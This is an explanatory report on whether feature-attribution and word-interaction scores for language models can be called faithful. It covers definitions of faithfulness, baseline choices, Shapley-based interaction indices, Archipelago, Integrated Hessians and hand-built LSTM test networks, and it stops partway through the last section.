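# Can feature-attribution explanations of a language model be called faithful when the true structure is uncertain?

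## What does it mean for an attribution explanation to be faithful?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. People use the scores to find faults, such as a classifier that relies on an irrelevant word, and to decide how far to trust a prediction. Both uses depend on the scores being faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what the model did. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows the correct scores for a network trained on ordinary text.

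### Tokens, scores and removal

A trained language model is a function $f$ whose input is a sequence of $N$ tokens, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$. To explain it, we treat its output as a single number, such as the probability of a particular next word, or of the label "negative" for a film review. An attribution is a list of $N$ scores, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$, one for each token.

Take "a sometimes tedious film", a phrase with which Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, illustrate the idea. The simplest way to score "tedious" is to remove it, run the model again and record how far the output falls. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, write this as

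$$\phi_i = v(\mathbf{x}) - v(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}),$$

where $v$ is the value function, the model's output when only a chosen subset of the tokens is present, and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the probability of "negative" is 0.90 for the whole phrase and 0.40 without "tedious". Then "tedious" scores 0.50. If the probability without "a" is 0.89, "a" scores 0.01.

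There are several ways to run the model "without" a token. One can delete the token and close the gap, but many methods replace it with a baseline, which may be a vector of zeros, a padding token (a filler symbol with no meaning), or another word drawn at random. These choices can give different scores. For example, replacing "tedious" with "brilliant" would probably lower the probability of "negative" more than replacing it with a padding token would. Some baselines also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Jumelet and Zuidema warn that a model may behave erratically on them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept the same subtraction as a definition of attribution only if the input with the gap resembles the training data.

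Other methods use gradients or average a token's effect over many subsets of the input, and these also require decisions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This alone does not show that any of the six is wrong, since two methods with different baselines may be measuring different things. But anyone who wants to know what the model relied on has to decide which method's scores to believe.

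### Faithful and plausible

In the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge has no reason to suspect it.

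The two qualities come apart in real models. Ju and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension system on top of BERT, a language model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. It chose the right option 65.7% of the time. They then replaced every question with an empty string and ran the same trained model again. On 64.0% of the items its answer stayed the same, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Ask a person to highlight the words that matter for answering, and the person will surely mark some of the question. A faithful attribution for many of these items would presumably give the question very little weight, and readers would find it absurd. ("Presumably", because the experiment shows that the model could do without the question, which is slightly weaker than showing that it made no use of the question when it had one.)

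For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either.

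The same authors conclude from this distinction that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation's quality nor gold labels (answers that people have marked as correct). People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, or supply correct explanations to score against, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. The authors object to gold labels because an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the labels bring in a view of what the model *should* do.

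Researchers easily break this rule, often without noticing. Ju and colleagues describe how the inventors of one attribution method argued for it using the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review. The method scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while rival methods did not, and the inventors counted this as evidence for their method. These scores match how a competent reader understands the phrase, but the method was supposed to show whether the network processed it that way.

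The rule may be a little too strict. Ju and colleagues concede that a method that works by erasing words or taking gradients has no access to human annotations, so if its scores resemble them, the resemblance plausibly comes from the model. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the method is faithful. Disagreement doesn't count against a method in the same way, because a model may rely on correlations that no person would use. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compared several kinds of highlighted explanation and found a tension between scoring well on faithfulness and matching human annotations, especially for explanations made of pairs of text spans.

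### Three assumptions and what they can refute

If a test of faithfulness can't rely on human judgement, it needs some other basis. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and identified three underlying assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically. Critics have used this argument against attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how much each position draws on every other, by training a second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. The assumption also applies to explanations that make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree fitted to a large network. The tree is unfaithful where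 its predictions differ from the network's.

Taken literally, the model assumption looks false. Two programs can sort every list correctly, one by swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the halves. Different explanations of the two programs would be correct. Neural networks also seem able to produce the same outputs in different ways, and Madsen and colleagues cite work in which models of indistinguishable accuracy received contradictory attributions for the same input.

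Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An attribution method is therefore unfaithful if a trivial rewording changes the explanation but not the prediction. Researchers have found many such cases. In one attack that Ju and colleagues discuss, changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by more than 20%, while the predicted label stayed the same. Ju and colleagues do not accept that this discredits the attribution methods, because the model's reasoning may have changed. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since with two labels even a model that reasoned at random would keep its answer half the time.

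The *linearity assumption* justifies explaining a prediction with a list of scores. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It leads to erasure tests, in which removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the prediction and removing the lowest-scoring ones should not. By this argument, the scores are wrong if the prediction doesn't respond as expected.

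Assuming that words affect a model's output independently is a strong assumption for language. Suppose a review contains the words "tedious, boring film", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 with either or both adjectives present and 0.40 with neither. Removing either adjective alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.50. All of that effect is a feature interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. An erasure test would wrongly refute a heat map that ranked "tedious" first. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, call the linearity assumption restrictive and vague. Methods that score groups of words were developed because of examples like this one.

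None of the three assumptions can be used to prove that an explanation method is faithful. One counterexample is enough for a refutation, but a proof based on the model assumption would have to cover every possible model that mimics the original, and a proof based on the prediction assumption would have to cover a very large share of the possible inputs, perhaps all of them. Passing a test therefore shows only that the method did not fail on the cases tried. Refutations are also conditional, because a failed test shows that the method is unfaithful or that the assumption does not hold for this model, and the test alone is not enough to determine which.

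### Faithful enough

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that no method could meet a strict standard of faithfulness. An explanation that a person can read approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information and must deviate from what the model does on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough will find such an input, so Jacovi and Goldberg expected papers proving particular methods unfaithful to keep appearing indefinitely, and they thought this was unproductive.

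They propose instead treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree could vary by model and task, so a method might work for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but fail for question answering. It could also vary across inputs, so one might have good reason to trust a method's explanation of a particular decision, or of a group of similar ones, even if the method is unreliable elsewhere. They leave the formal definition to others.

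*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) reviews one such definition from work on graph networks, models whose inputs are nodes and edges. The definition takes the harmonic mean of two quantities, how stable the prediction is when everything outside the explanation changes and how readily the prediction changes when the explanation itself is disturbed. A harmonic mean is low when either part is low, so an explanation cannot score high by including the whole input. This replaces a yes-or-no judgment with a score, but it sets no threshold for how high the score must be. It also has every problem that comes with deciding what counts as disturbing an input.

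### What recent definitions require

Definitions from 2025 and 2026 require an explanation to be true of the model, but they differ in which facts about the model it has to match.

The most demanding definition comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which reserves the term "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's internal activations layer by layer. An explanation that only reproduces the outputs has "behavioural faithfulness". This distinction amounts to rejecting the model assumption. Under it, the two sorting programs would behave alike but have different explanations. A plain list of token scores describes no intermediate steps, so it is hard to see how it could meet the stricter standard. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) requires only that the words an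 explanation picks out be causally linked to the prediction.

According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper applies this idea to explanations that 18 language models wrote of their own answers. Other models guessed each model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation, and made 11% to 37% fewer wrong guesses when they had it. Unlike in the user studies that Jacovi and Goldberg rejected, the observer here predicts the model's answer rather than solving the task. But an explanation could improve such predictions while misdescribing the model's inner workings.

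*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives the narrowest definition, calling an explanation tool inherently faithful only if running the model can show whether the tool's central statement is true. "With this token replaced by padding, the output is 0.40" can be checked this way, but "This token was important" can be checked only once someone defines importance as the result of a particular run. Madsen and colleagues likewise define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a margin of error.

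Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this variety arises because an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a vector of scores doesn't specify one. The scores could be a forecast of how the output changes when each token changes, a ranking, or a way of selecting the few tokens that matter. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common notation and proved that some can rank the same two explanations of one output in opposite orders. They treat faithfulness as a single requirement with some parts unspecified, which the intended use of the explanation has to determine. This seems right, and it means that the question of whether an attribution is faithful has no answer until someone specifies what the scores are supposed to mean.

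### Two uncertainties

Suppose we take high scores for a pair of words to mean that the model combines those words to reach its output. The obvious way to test an attribution method is to compare its scores with the structure of the sentence. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge two uncertainties in that comparison when they turn from artificial languages to English.

We can be uncertain about both the structure of a sentence and the structure the model uses to process it. Linguists describe sentences with several kinds of structure, and Jumelet and Zuidema hold that no single hierarchy captures them all. Even when nobody disputes a sentence's structure, we do not know which relations between its words the model uses.

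People can agree on the structure of a sentence without knowing how a model processes it. In a dependency tree, which links every word except the root to one parent word, "sometimes" attaches to "tedious" and "tedious" to "film". Even if everyone agrees on that tree, a classifier could label the phrase negative because it contains "tedious", regardless of the words next to it. A faithful attribution would then show no interaction between "sometimes" and "tedious", and so would disagree with a correct tree. Similarly, the definition of faithfulness that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu treats a correct argument for the right answer as independent of how the model decided.

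Finding a syntax tree inside the network does not show that the model uses it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activations. Madsen and colleagues stress that a probe can be perfectly accurate about a property the model ignores when it makes its prediction. A low match between attribution scores and a syntax tree therefore has at least three possible causes: the method misrepresents the model, the model does not rely on that tree, or the tree leaves out the structure that matters for the task.

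## How do attribution methods measure interactions between words?

Every method of measuring interactions between words involves two choices: what to put in place of a missing word (the baseline), and how to turn the model's resulting outputs into a score. Jumelet and Zuidema treat these choices as separate, so a researcher can pair most baselines with most ways of counting influence, and they built several new methods from such pairings. For the same phrase and model, different combinations can produce very different scores even when every calculation is exact.

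### What single-word scores hide

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not very good" and outputs a number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. Three words have eight subsets, so the value function $v$ has eight values (invented for this example):

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 1 |
| not, very | −0.2 |
| not, good | −0.6 |
| very, good | 1.4 |
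| not, very, good | −0.8 |

A common way to reduce such a table to one score per word is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earns together. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a random process. We add the words one at a time in a random order and credit each word with the change in the output when it arrives. The Shapley value is the word's average credit over all orders:

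$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} \frac{t!\,(N-t-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

Here $T$ runs over all subsets of the other words, $t$ is the number of words in $T$, and $v(T)$ is the output when only the words in $T$ are present.

For our phrase the Shapley values are −1.1 for "not", 0.3 for "good" and 0 for "very". They add up to −0.8, the difference between the output for the whole phrase and the output for no words. This property is called efficiency or completeness. But the zero for "very" is misleading, because someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the word has no effect on the output. In one of the six orders, "very" is added to "good" and raises the output by 0.4. In two others, it is added to "not" and "good" and lowers the output by 0.2, so the effects cancel in the average.

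Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) give an even starker case in *Explaining Explanations*. Their two-input network has a high output when exactly one input is on. They scored the inputs with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With both inputs on, two strong effects cancelled, so the scores were the same as with both inputs off, when there were no effects at all.

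To recover what the single scores lose, we can compare the effect of a word when another word is present with its effect when that word is absent:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is zero if word $j$ changes the output by the same amount with or without word $i$. The context $T$ is the set of other words present. For "not" and "good" in an empty context, the formula gives −0.6 + 0.2 − 1 + 0 = −1.4. With "very" in the context, it gives −0.8 + 0.2 − 1.4 + 0 = −2.0. So the pair has two different interactions in a three-word phrase, and a method that reports one number has to combine them.

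### What replaces a missing word

The eight outputs in the table depend on how we run the model with words missing. The cheapest option is a *static* baseline, which puts the same fixed replacement $\mathbf{x}'$ in every gap:

$$v(\mathbf{x}_S) = f(\mathbf{x}_S \cup \mathbf{x}'_{\setminus S}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_S$ contains the words that we keep and $\mathbf{x}'_{\setminus S}$ fills the remaining positions. Zero vectors and padding tokens are both static baselines. One run of the model is enough for each subset, but every score then depends on how the model happens to treat that one replacement.

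An *expected* baseline reduces this dependence. We compute the attribution many times, each time with a different static baseline from some collection of texts $D$, and average the results:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}'\sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{x}')\bigr].$$

An *interventional* baseline averages the model's outputs instead of the finished attributions:

$$v(\mathbf{x}_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}'_{\setminus S}}\bigl[f(\mathbf{x}_S \cup \mathbf{x}'_{\setminus S})\bigr].$$

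We draw the replacements from a distribution that doesn't depend on the words we keep. Jumelet and Zuidema use three versions. One draws each word according to its overall frequency in a corpus, one according to its frequency at that position in the sentence, and one draws all the missing words jointly, so that they at least fit one another. If expected and interventional baselines draw whole texts from the same distribution, they give the same scores for a method that only adds and subtracts outputs, because averaging before or after subtracting gives the same result. The scores can differ when a method squares the differences.

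An *observational* baseline draws replacements that fit the words we keep:

$$v(\mathbf{x}_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}'_{\setminus S}}\bigl[f(\mathbf{x}_S \cup \mathbf{x}'_{\setminus S}) \mid \mathbf{x}_S\bigr].$$

For ordinary text this distribution is hard to obtain, so researchers use a second language model to fill the gaps.

If we remove "not" from our phrase, an interventional baseline might give the classifier "table very good", while an observational one would more often give it "was very good" or "really very good". According to Sarpong and Commey, the two kinds of baseline agree only when the features are statistically independent. Neighbouring words rarely are, so the choice of baseline nearly always matters for language.

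### Should the replacements fit the remaining words?

The dispute over this question started with SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. Its inventors defined the value function observationally, but computed it interventionally because that was easier, and presented the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version was the correct one. They worried that other researchers would try to improve the package by making it compute the observational version instead.

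Their main example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is simply the first input: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Suppose we explain the output for the input (1, 1). With no inputs known, the average output is ½. If we know only the second input and use an observational baseline, we can infer that the first is 1 as well, so the expected output rises to 1. The Shapley value of the second input is therefore

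$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\tfrac{1}{2}) + (1-1)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{4},$$

although the model never uses it. With an interventional baseline, knowing the second input leaves the expected output at ½, and its score is 0.

Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the second answer. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things in the world that those inputs represent. To measure the effect of one input, we set it by hand and leave the others as they would have been, which breaks its correlation with them.

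The same example shows how conditioning affects interactions. With the observational baseline, $\Delta_{12}(\varnothing) = 1 - 1 - 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the method assigns an interaction to an input the model uses and one it ignores. With the interventional baseline, the result is $1 - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) establishes a general version of this contrast for the Shapley-Taylor index, discussed below. An interventional value function guarantees that the index gives a score of zero to any feature the explained function ignores, but an observational one does not. This matters when looking for grammar in a model, because grammar makes words predict one another. An observational baseline could therefore produce an interaction between a verb and its subject even if the model does not use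 their relation.

The case for conditioning is that the alternative produces unnatural inputs such as "table very good", on which a model may behave erratically. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accept both arguments and say that the right choice depends on the purpose. They tested this on two problems. For the first, they trained a linear model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the top ones to their average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This makes sense, since resetting a feature that the model doesn't use can't change the prediction. For the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread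 credit to genes that the fitted model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

Chen and colleagues call the first goal being true to the model and the second being true to the data, and say that most explanations should aim for the first. Faithfulness is about the model, so this seems to favour interventional baselines, but their models were linear, and a linear model responds to a feature in the same way whether or not the rest of the input is realistic. A language model may respond differently when the input is unrealistic. Observational baselines can also hide the model's reliance on a word. If we remove "Kong" from "Hong Kong", a good gap-filling model will put it back, and the output will hardly change however much the classifier relies on it. Either kind of baseline can therefore misrepresent a language model, so anyone who reports a score has to say which one they used.

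### Removing words together and keeping them together

The simplest way to score a pair, group ablation, is to remove both words and record the change:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = v(\mathbf{x}) - v(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus ij}).$$

With a static baseline, this takes one run for the full input and one for each pair. For our phrase it gives:

- not and good: −0.8 − 0 = −0.8
- not and very: −0.8 − 1 = −1.8
- very and good: −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6

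By this measure, "not" and "very" are the strongest pair by a wide margin, yet they don't interact at all in an empty context (−0.2 + 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0). Their score is large because removing them leaves "good" alone, with its full value of 1. Most of the −1.8 comes from "not" reversing "good".

A group-ablation score includes each word's separate effect, the interaction between the two words, and their interactions with every other word. Two strong words would therefore get a high score even in a model with no interactions, where word scores are simply added up. Group ablation correctly measures how much the two words matter together, but it is a poor measure of interaction as this report defines it.

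One repair is to measure how much one word's score changes when the other word is missing. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, take any attribution method $A$ and define the interaction of two groups of words $g_i$ and $g_j$ as

$$\bigl|A(g_i) - A_{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(g_j) - A_{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|,$$

where $A_{-g_j}(g_i)$ is the score of $g_i$ with $g_j$ taken away. If $A$ removes one word at a time, "not" scores −2.2 in the full phrase and −0.2 without "good". "Good" scores −0.6 in the full phrase and 1.4 without "not". The changes are 2.0 each, which makes 4.0 for the pair, against 1.2 for "not" and "very" and 0.4 for "very" and "good". In this version the score is just twice the size of $\Delta_{ij}$ with all the other words present. The method repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest score,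 and the total number of model runs grows with the square of the sentence length. Unlike several earlier methods, it can join words that are not adjacent, such as "has a" and "available" in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A different choice of $A$ can produce a different hierarchy for the same sentence. The paper defends this on the grounds that the scores of different attribution methods don't mean the same thing.

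Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, separates finding interactions from scoring them. To find them, it computes $\Delta_{ij}$ twice, once with all the other words present and once with none, and averages the squares. (The published formula also divides by the distance between input and baseline, which Tsang and colleagues set to 1 for text.) Looking at only two contexts keeps the number of model runs roughly proportional to the square of the number of words. The price is that the method can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other words are present and others are missing. It then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups and scores each group $\mathcal{I}$ by keeping it and filling every other position from a static baseline:

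$$\Gamma_{\mathcal{I}} = v(\mathcal{I}) - v(\varnothing).$$

In our phrase the detection scores are 2.98 for "not" and "good", 0.18 for "not" and "very", and 0.10 for "very" and "good". Since none of these is zero, merging every pair that interacts puts all three words in one group with a score of −0.8, which is complete but adds no new information. If we keep only the top pair, "not good" gets −0.6 and "very" gets 0, and the scores no longer add up to −0.8. So users have to pick a cut-off. Tsang and colleagues merged the three strongest pairs in their diagrams for text. *H-Sets* (2026), which still uses Archipelago as a comparison for image classifiers, fixed the number of groups at five.

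Archipelago's score for a group also deliberately includes the separate effects of its words. Suppose "bad" alone gives −0.6, "awful" alone gives −0.7 and "bad awful" gives −0.9 (these numbers are also invented). The second word adds less than it would alone, so the interaction is −0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = +0.4. Archipelago would instead score the pair −0.9, because Tsang and colleagues thought a positive score for "bad awful" would confuse readers. They argue that non-additivity is useful for detecting an interaction but makes a poor attribution score for it.

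They supported this with a comparison on BERT, using film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of individual phrases. Among the most extreme scores, Archipelago's correlated with the human ratings at 0.836, the Shapley-Taylor index's at 0.286 and the Shapley interaction index's at −0.018. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because people rated how positive each phrase was as a whole, and a correct measure of non-additivity need not match such ratings. Group ablation, which also includes the words' separate effects, reached 0.639.

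A second test in the same paper used functions with known interactions instead of human ratings. All three methods found every interaction in a sum of products. On three functions built from conditions such as "these twenty features all have their original values", Archipelago's detector still ranked the pairs perfectly, while the two Shapley indices did about as well as guessing. Tsang and colleagues explain that the Shapley indices were not designed for the contexts that these functions depend on. The functions suited the two contexts that Archipelago checks, so the test mostly confirms that Archipelago finds the interactions its definition covers.

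### Averaging over every context

The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) use $\Delta_{ij}$ in every possible context and take a weighted average. For pairs,

$$\text{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{t!\,(N-t-2)!}{(N-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T), \qquad \text{STII}_{ij} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{T} \binom{N-1}{t}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T),$$

where $T$ now runs over the subsets of words other than $i$ and $j$.

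SII and STII both weight each context by how often it occurs when words are added in random order. SII treats the two words as a single item, and the context is the words added before it. STII keeps them separate, and the context is the words added before both of them. With three words, the third word comes before the single item half the time, but before both separate words only a third of the time. SII therefore gives equal weight to the empty context and the context containing the third word, while STII gives them weights of two thirds and one third.

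| Pair | $\Delta$ without the third word | $\Delta$ with the third word | SII | STII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −1.4 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| not, very | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| very, good | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For "not" and "good", for instance, STII is ⅔ × (−1.4) + ⅓ × (−2.0) = −1.6.

The third word lowers $\Delta$ by 0.6 for every pair. This −0.6 is the three-way interaction, the part of the output that appears only when all three words are present. SII adds half of it to each of the three pairs' scores, counting it one and a half times in total, while STII adds a third to each and counts it once. In a longer sentence, both indices give each pair a share of every larger interaction that includes the pair.

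Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the overcounting as a defect. In STII, a single word's score is its effect on its own, so our phrase has single-word scores of −0.2, 0 and 1, and pair scores that sum to −1.6. The total is −0.8, as efficiency requires. The SII pair scores alone sum to −1.9. Adjusting the single-word scores can restore the total, but "very" then gets 0.1, although the word by itself leaves the output at 0. They also consider a model that outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Every SII pair score is zero, even though the output depends entirely on combinations. With three inputs, the interaction between any two is +1 when the third is off and −1 when it is on, and SII weights these equally, so they cancel.

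SII does have a clear meaning, however, as the first word's Shapley value when the second word is always present minus its Shapley value when the second word is always absent. For "not", these values are −1.9 with "good" and −0.2 without it, a difference of −1.7. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), SII is the only index that satisfies this recursive property together with three standard requirements (linearity, symmetry and a rule for features with no joint effects). STII is the only index that satisfies the same three requirements along with efficiency and a rule that keeps larger interactions out of the lower-order scores. Choosing between SII and STII therefore means choosing between the recursive property and the combination of efficiency and that rule.

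For longer sentences, SII gives the same total weight to contexts of every size, while STII gives the most to the empty context and steadily less as the context grows. STII therefore relies more than SII on inputs that are missing most of their words, where the baseline matters most.

Both indices need the model's output for all $2^N$ subsets of the words, which is 16,384 subsets for 14 words and more than a billion for 30. One can sample random orders of the words instead. Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to pick out a few influential words and computed STII only among those, and newer algorithms such as SPEX estimate interactions in much longer inputs. In a classifier of film reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a large interaction for the negation in "won't be disappointed", as expected, and another between "A" and "crisp" in a review that opened with those words.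 They think the model gave "crisp" more weight because it came at the start of the review, and note that grammar books don't list this kind of emphasis. If they are right, a faithful method should report this interaction.

### Second derivatives

If a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, we can measure interaction without removing anything. The first derivative of $f$ with respect to one input says how fast the output changes as that input changes. The second derivative says how this rate changes as another input changes. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, and squaring an entry gives a score for the pair:

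$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left[\frac{\partial^2 f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]^2.$$

This method needs no baseline, but it requires access to the inside of the model. A language model represents each word as a long vector, so a pair of words corresponds to a block of second derivatives, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of input neurons. Squaring the derivatives also removes their signs, so the score can't distinguish a word that strengthens another from a word that reverses it. And because the Hessian describes only tiny changes around the actual input, it can miss an interaction completely. In the two-input network of Janizek and colleagues, the output is flat near all four combinations of on and off, so all the second derivatives there are zero, even though the inputs cancel each other.

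Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, deals with this by applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores. The result measures how much word $j$ contributes to the contribution of word $i$. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha\beta(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

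The method integrates second derivatives along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it detects the cancellation in the two-input network. The scores are signed, and together with each feature's score for itself they add up to $f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}')$.

The formula above does not always separate interactions from individual effects. Take $f = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1. Neither input changes the output alone, so the whole output of 1 is interaction, and SII and STII both give the pair a score of 1. The formula instead gives $\Gamma_{12} = \int\!\int \alpha\beta\,d\alpha\,d\beta = \tfrac{1}{4}$ and the same value for $\Gamma_{21}$, which together make up half the output. The other half goes to the self-scores, $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as what remains of a feature's effect after its interactions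 are subtracted.

Networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cause a further difficulty. Their outputs form flat pieces joined at edges, and second derivatives on a flat piece are zero. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training and compute the scores on the altered network. They cite a proof that the outputs barely change, but the explanation still describes a slightly different model.

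Integrated Hessians is slow for small inputs but scales better than SII to large ones. On a small network with 500 input features, SII would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples, even with only 200 random samples per estimate. Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to compare two models that read "this movie was not bad". A transformer, which correctly labelled the sentence positive, had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network, which labelled it negative, had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad". This is an appealing explanation of why the labels differed, but it is based on a single sentence.

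### Which pair is the strongest?

The eight outputs for "not very good" determine the scores of every method except the two derivative ones, which depend on what the model does between the points in the table. If we ignore the signs, SII and STII rank the pair "not" and "good" first, and group ablation ranks "not" and "very" first. Archipelago's scoring formula, applied to each pair, ranks "very" and "good" first, with a score of 1.4 against −0.6 and −0.2 for the other two pairs. Each pair in the phrase therefore ranks first under at least one published formula.

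The methods use the same model and baseline, and each number is exact, so none of the results is wrong. Removing "not" and "very" changes the output more than removing any other pair, and keeping "very good" while dropping "not" has a larger effect than keeping any other pair. The combined effect of "not" and "good" differs most from the sum of their separate effects. These findings conflict only if we shorten each one to "this pair interacts most strongly".

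We have to state what quantity an interaction score measures and which baseline it uses before we can call it faithful. Otherwise, comparing the scores with a syntax tree could favour one method over another even when both describe the model correctly.

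## What can be tested when the correct structure is known?

We can test whether an attribution method misdescribes a model only if we already know what the model does. We don't know this for models processing English text, so researchers use small artificial tasks with exact rules. Some write a network's weights by hand, producing a white-box model. Others train a network in the usual way on data designed so that, ideally, only one strategy succeeds, producing a grey-box model. Hand-written weights give more certainty about what the network does, but trained networks are more like the ones people want explained.

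### Networks with hand-written weights

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four networks that solve their tasks perfectly. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory vector $c$, which it updates at each step $t$:

$$c^{(t)} = k^{(t)} \odot c^{(t-1)} + w^{(t)} \odot g^{(t)}.$$

Here $g$ is new information, $k$ controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, and $w$ controls how much of the new information it writes. Both controls, called gates, lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

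In the simplest task, the network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Hao fixed both gates at almost exactly 1, so the memory is a running total that rises by a fixed amount for each a and falls by the same amount for each b.

A harder task is to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with other letters allowed in between. Hao solved it with two networks. The first keeps seven counts, one for each letter and one each for the b's, c's and d's that complete a listed pair. After aaabbc, the letter counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the completion counts are 2, 1 and 0. The second simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. This network clears its memory at every step and stores only the current state and the latest letter. The two networks give the same answer for every string.

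The fourth network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and predicts the closing bracket that must come next. It keeps the unclosed brackets on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed.

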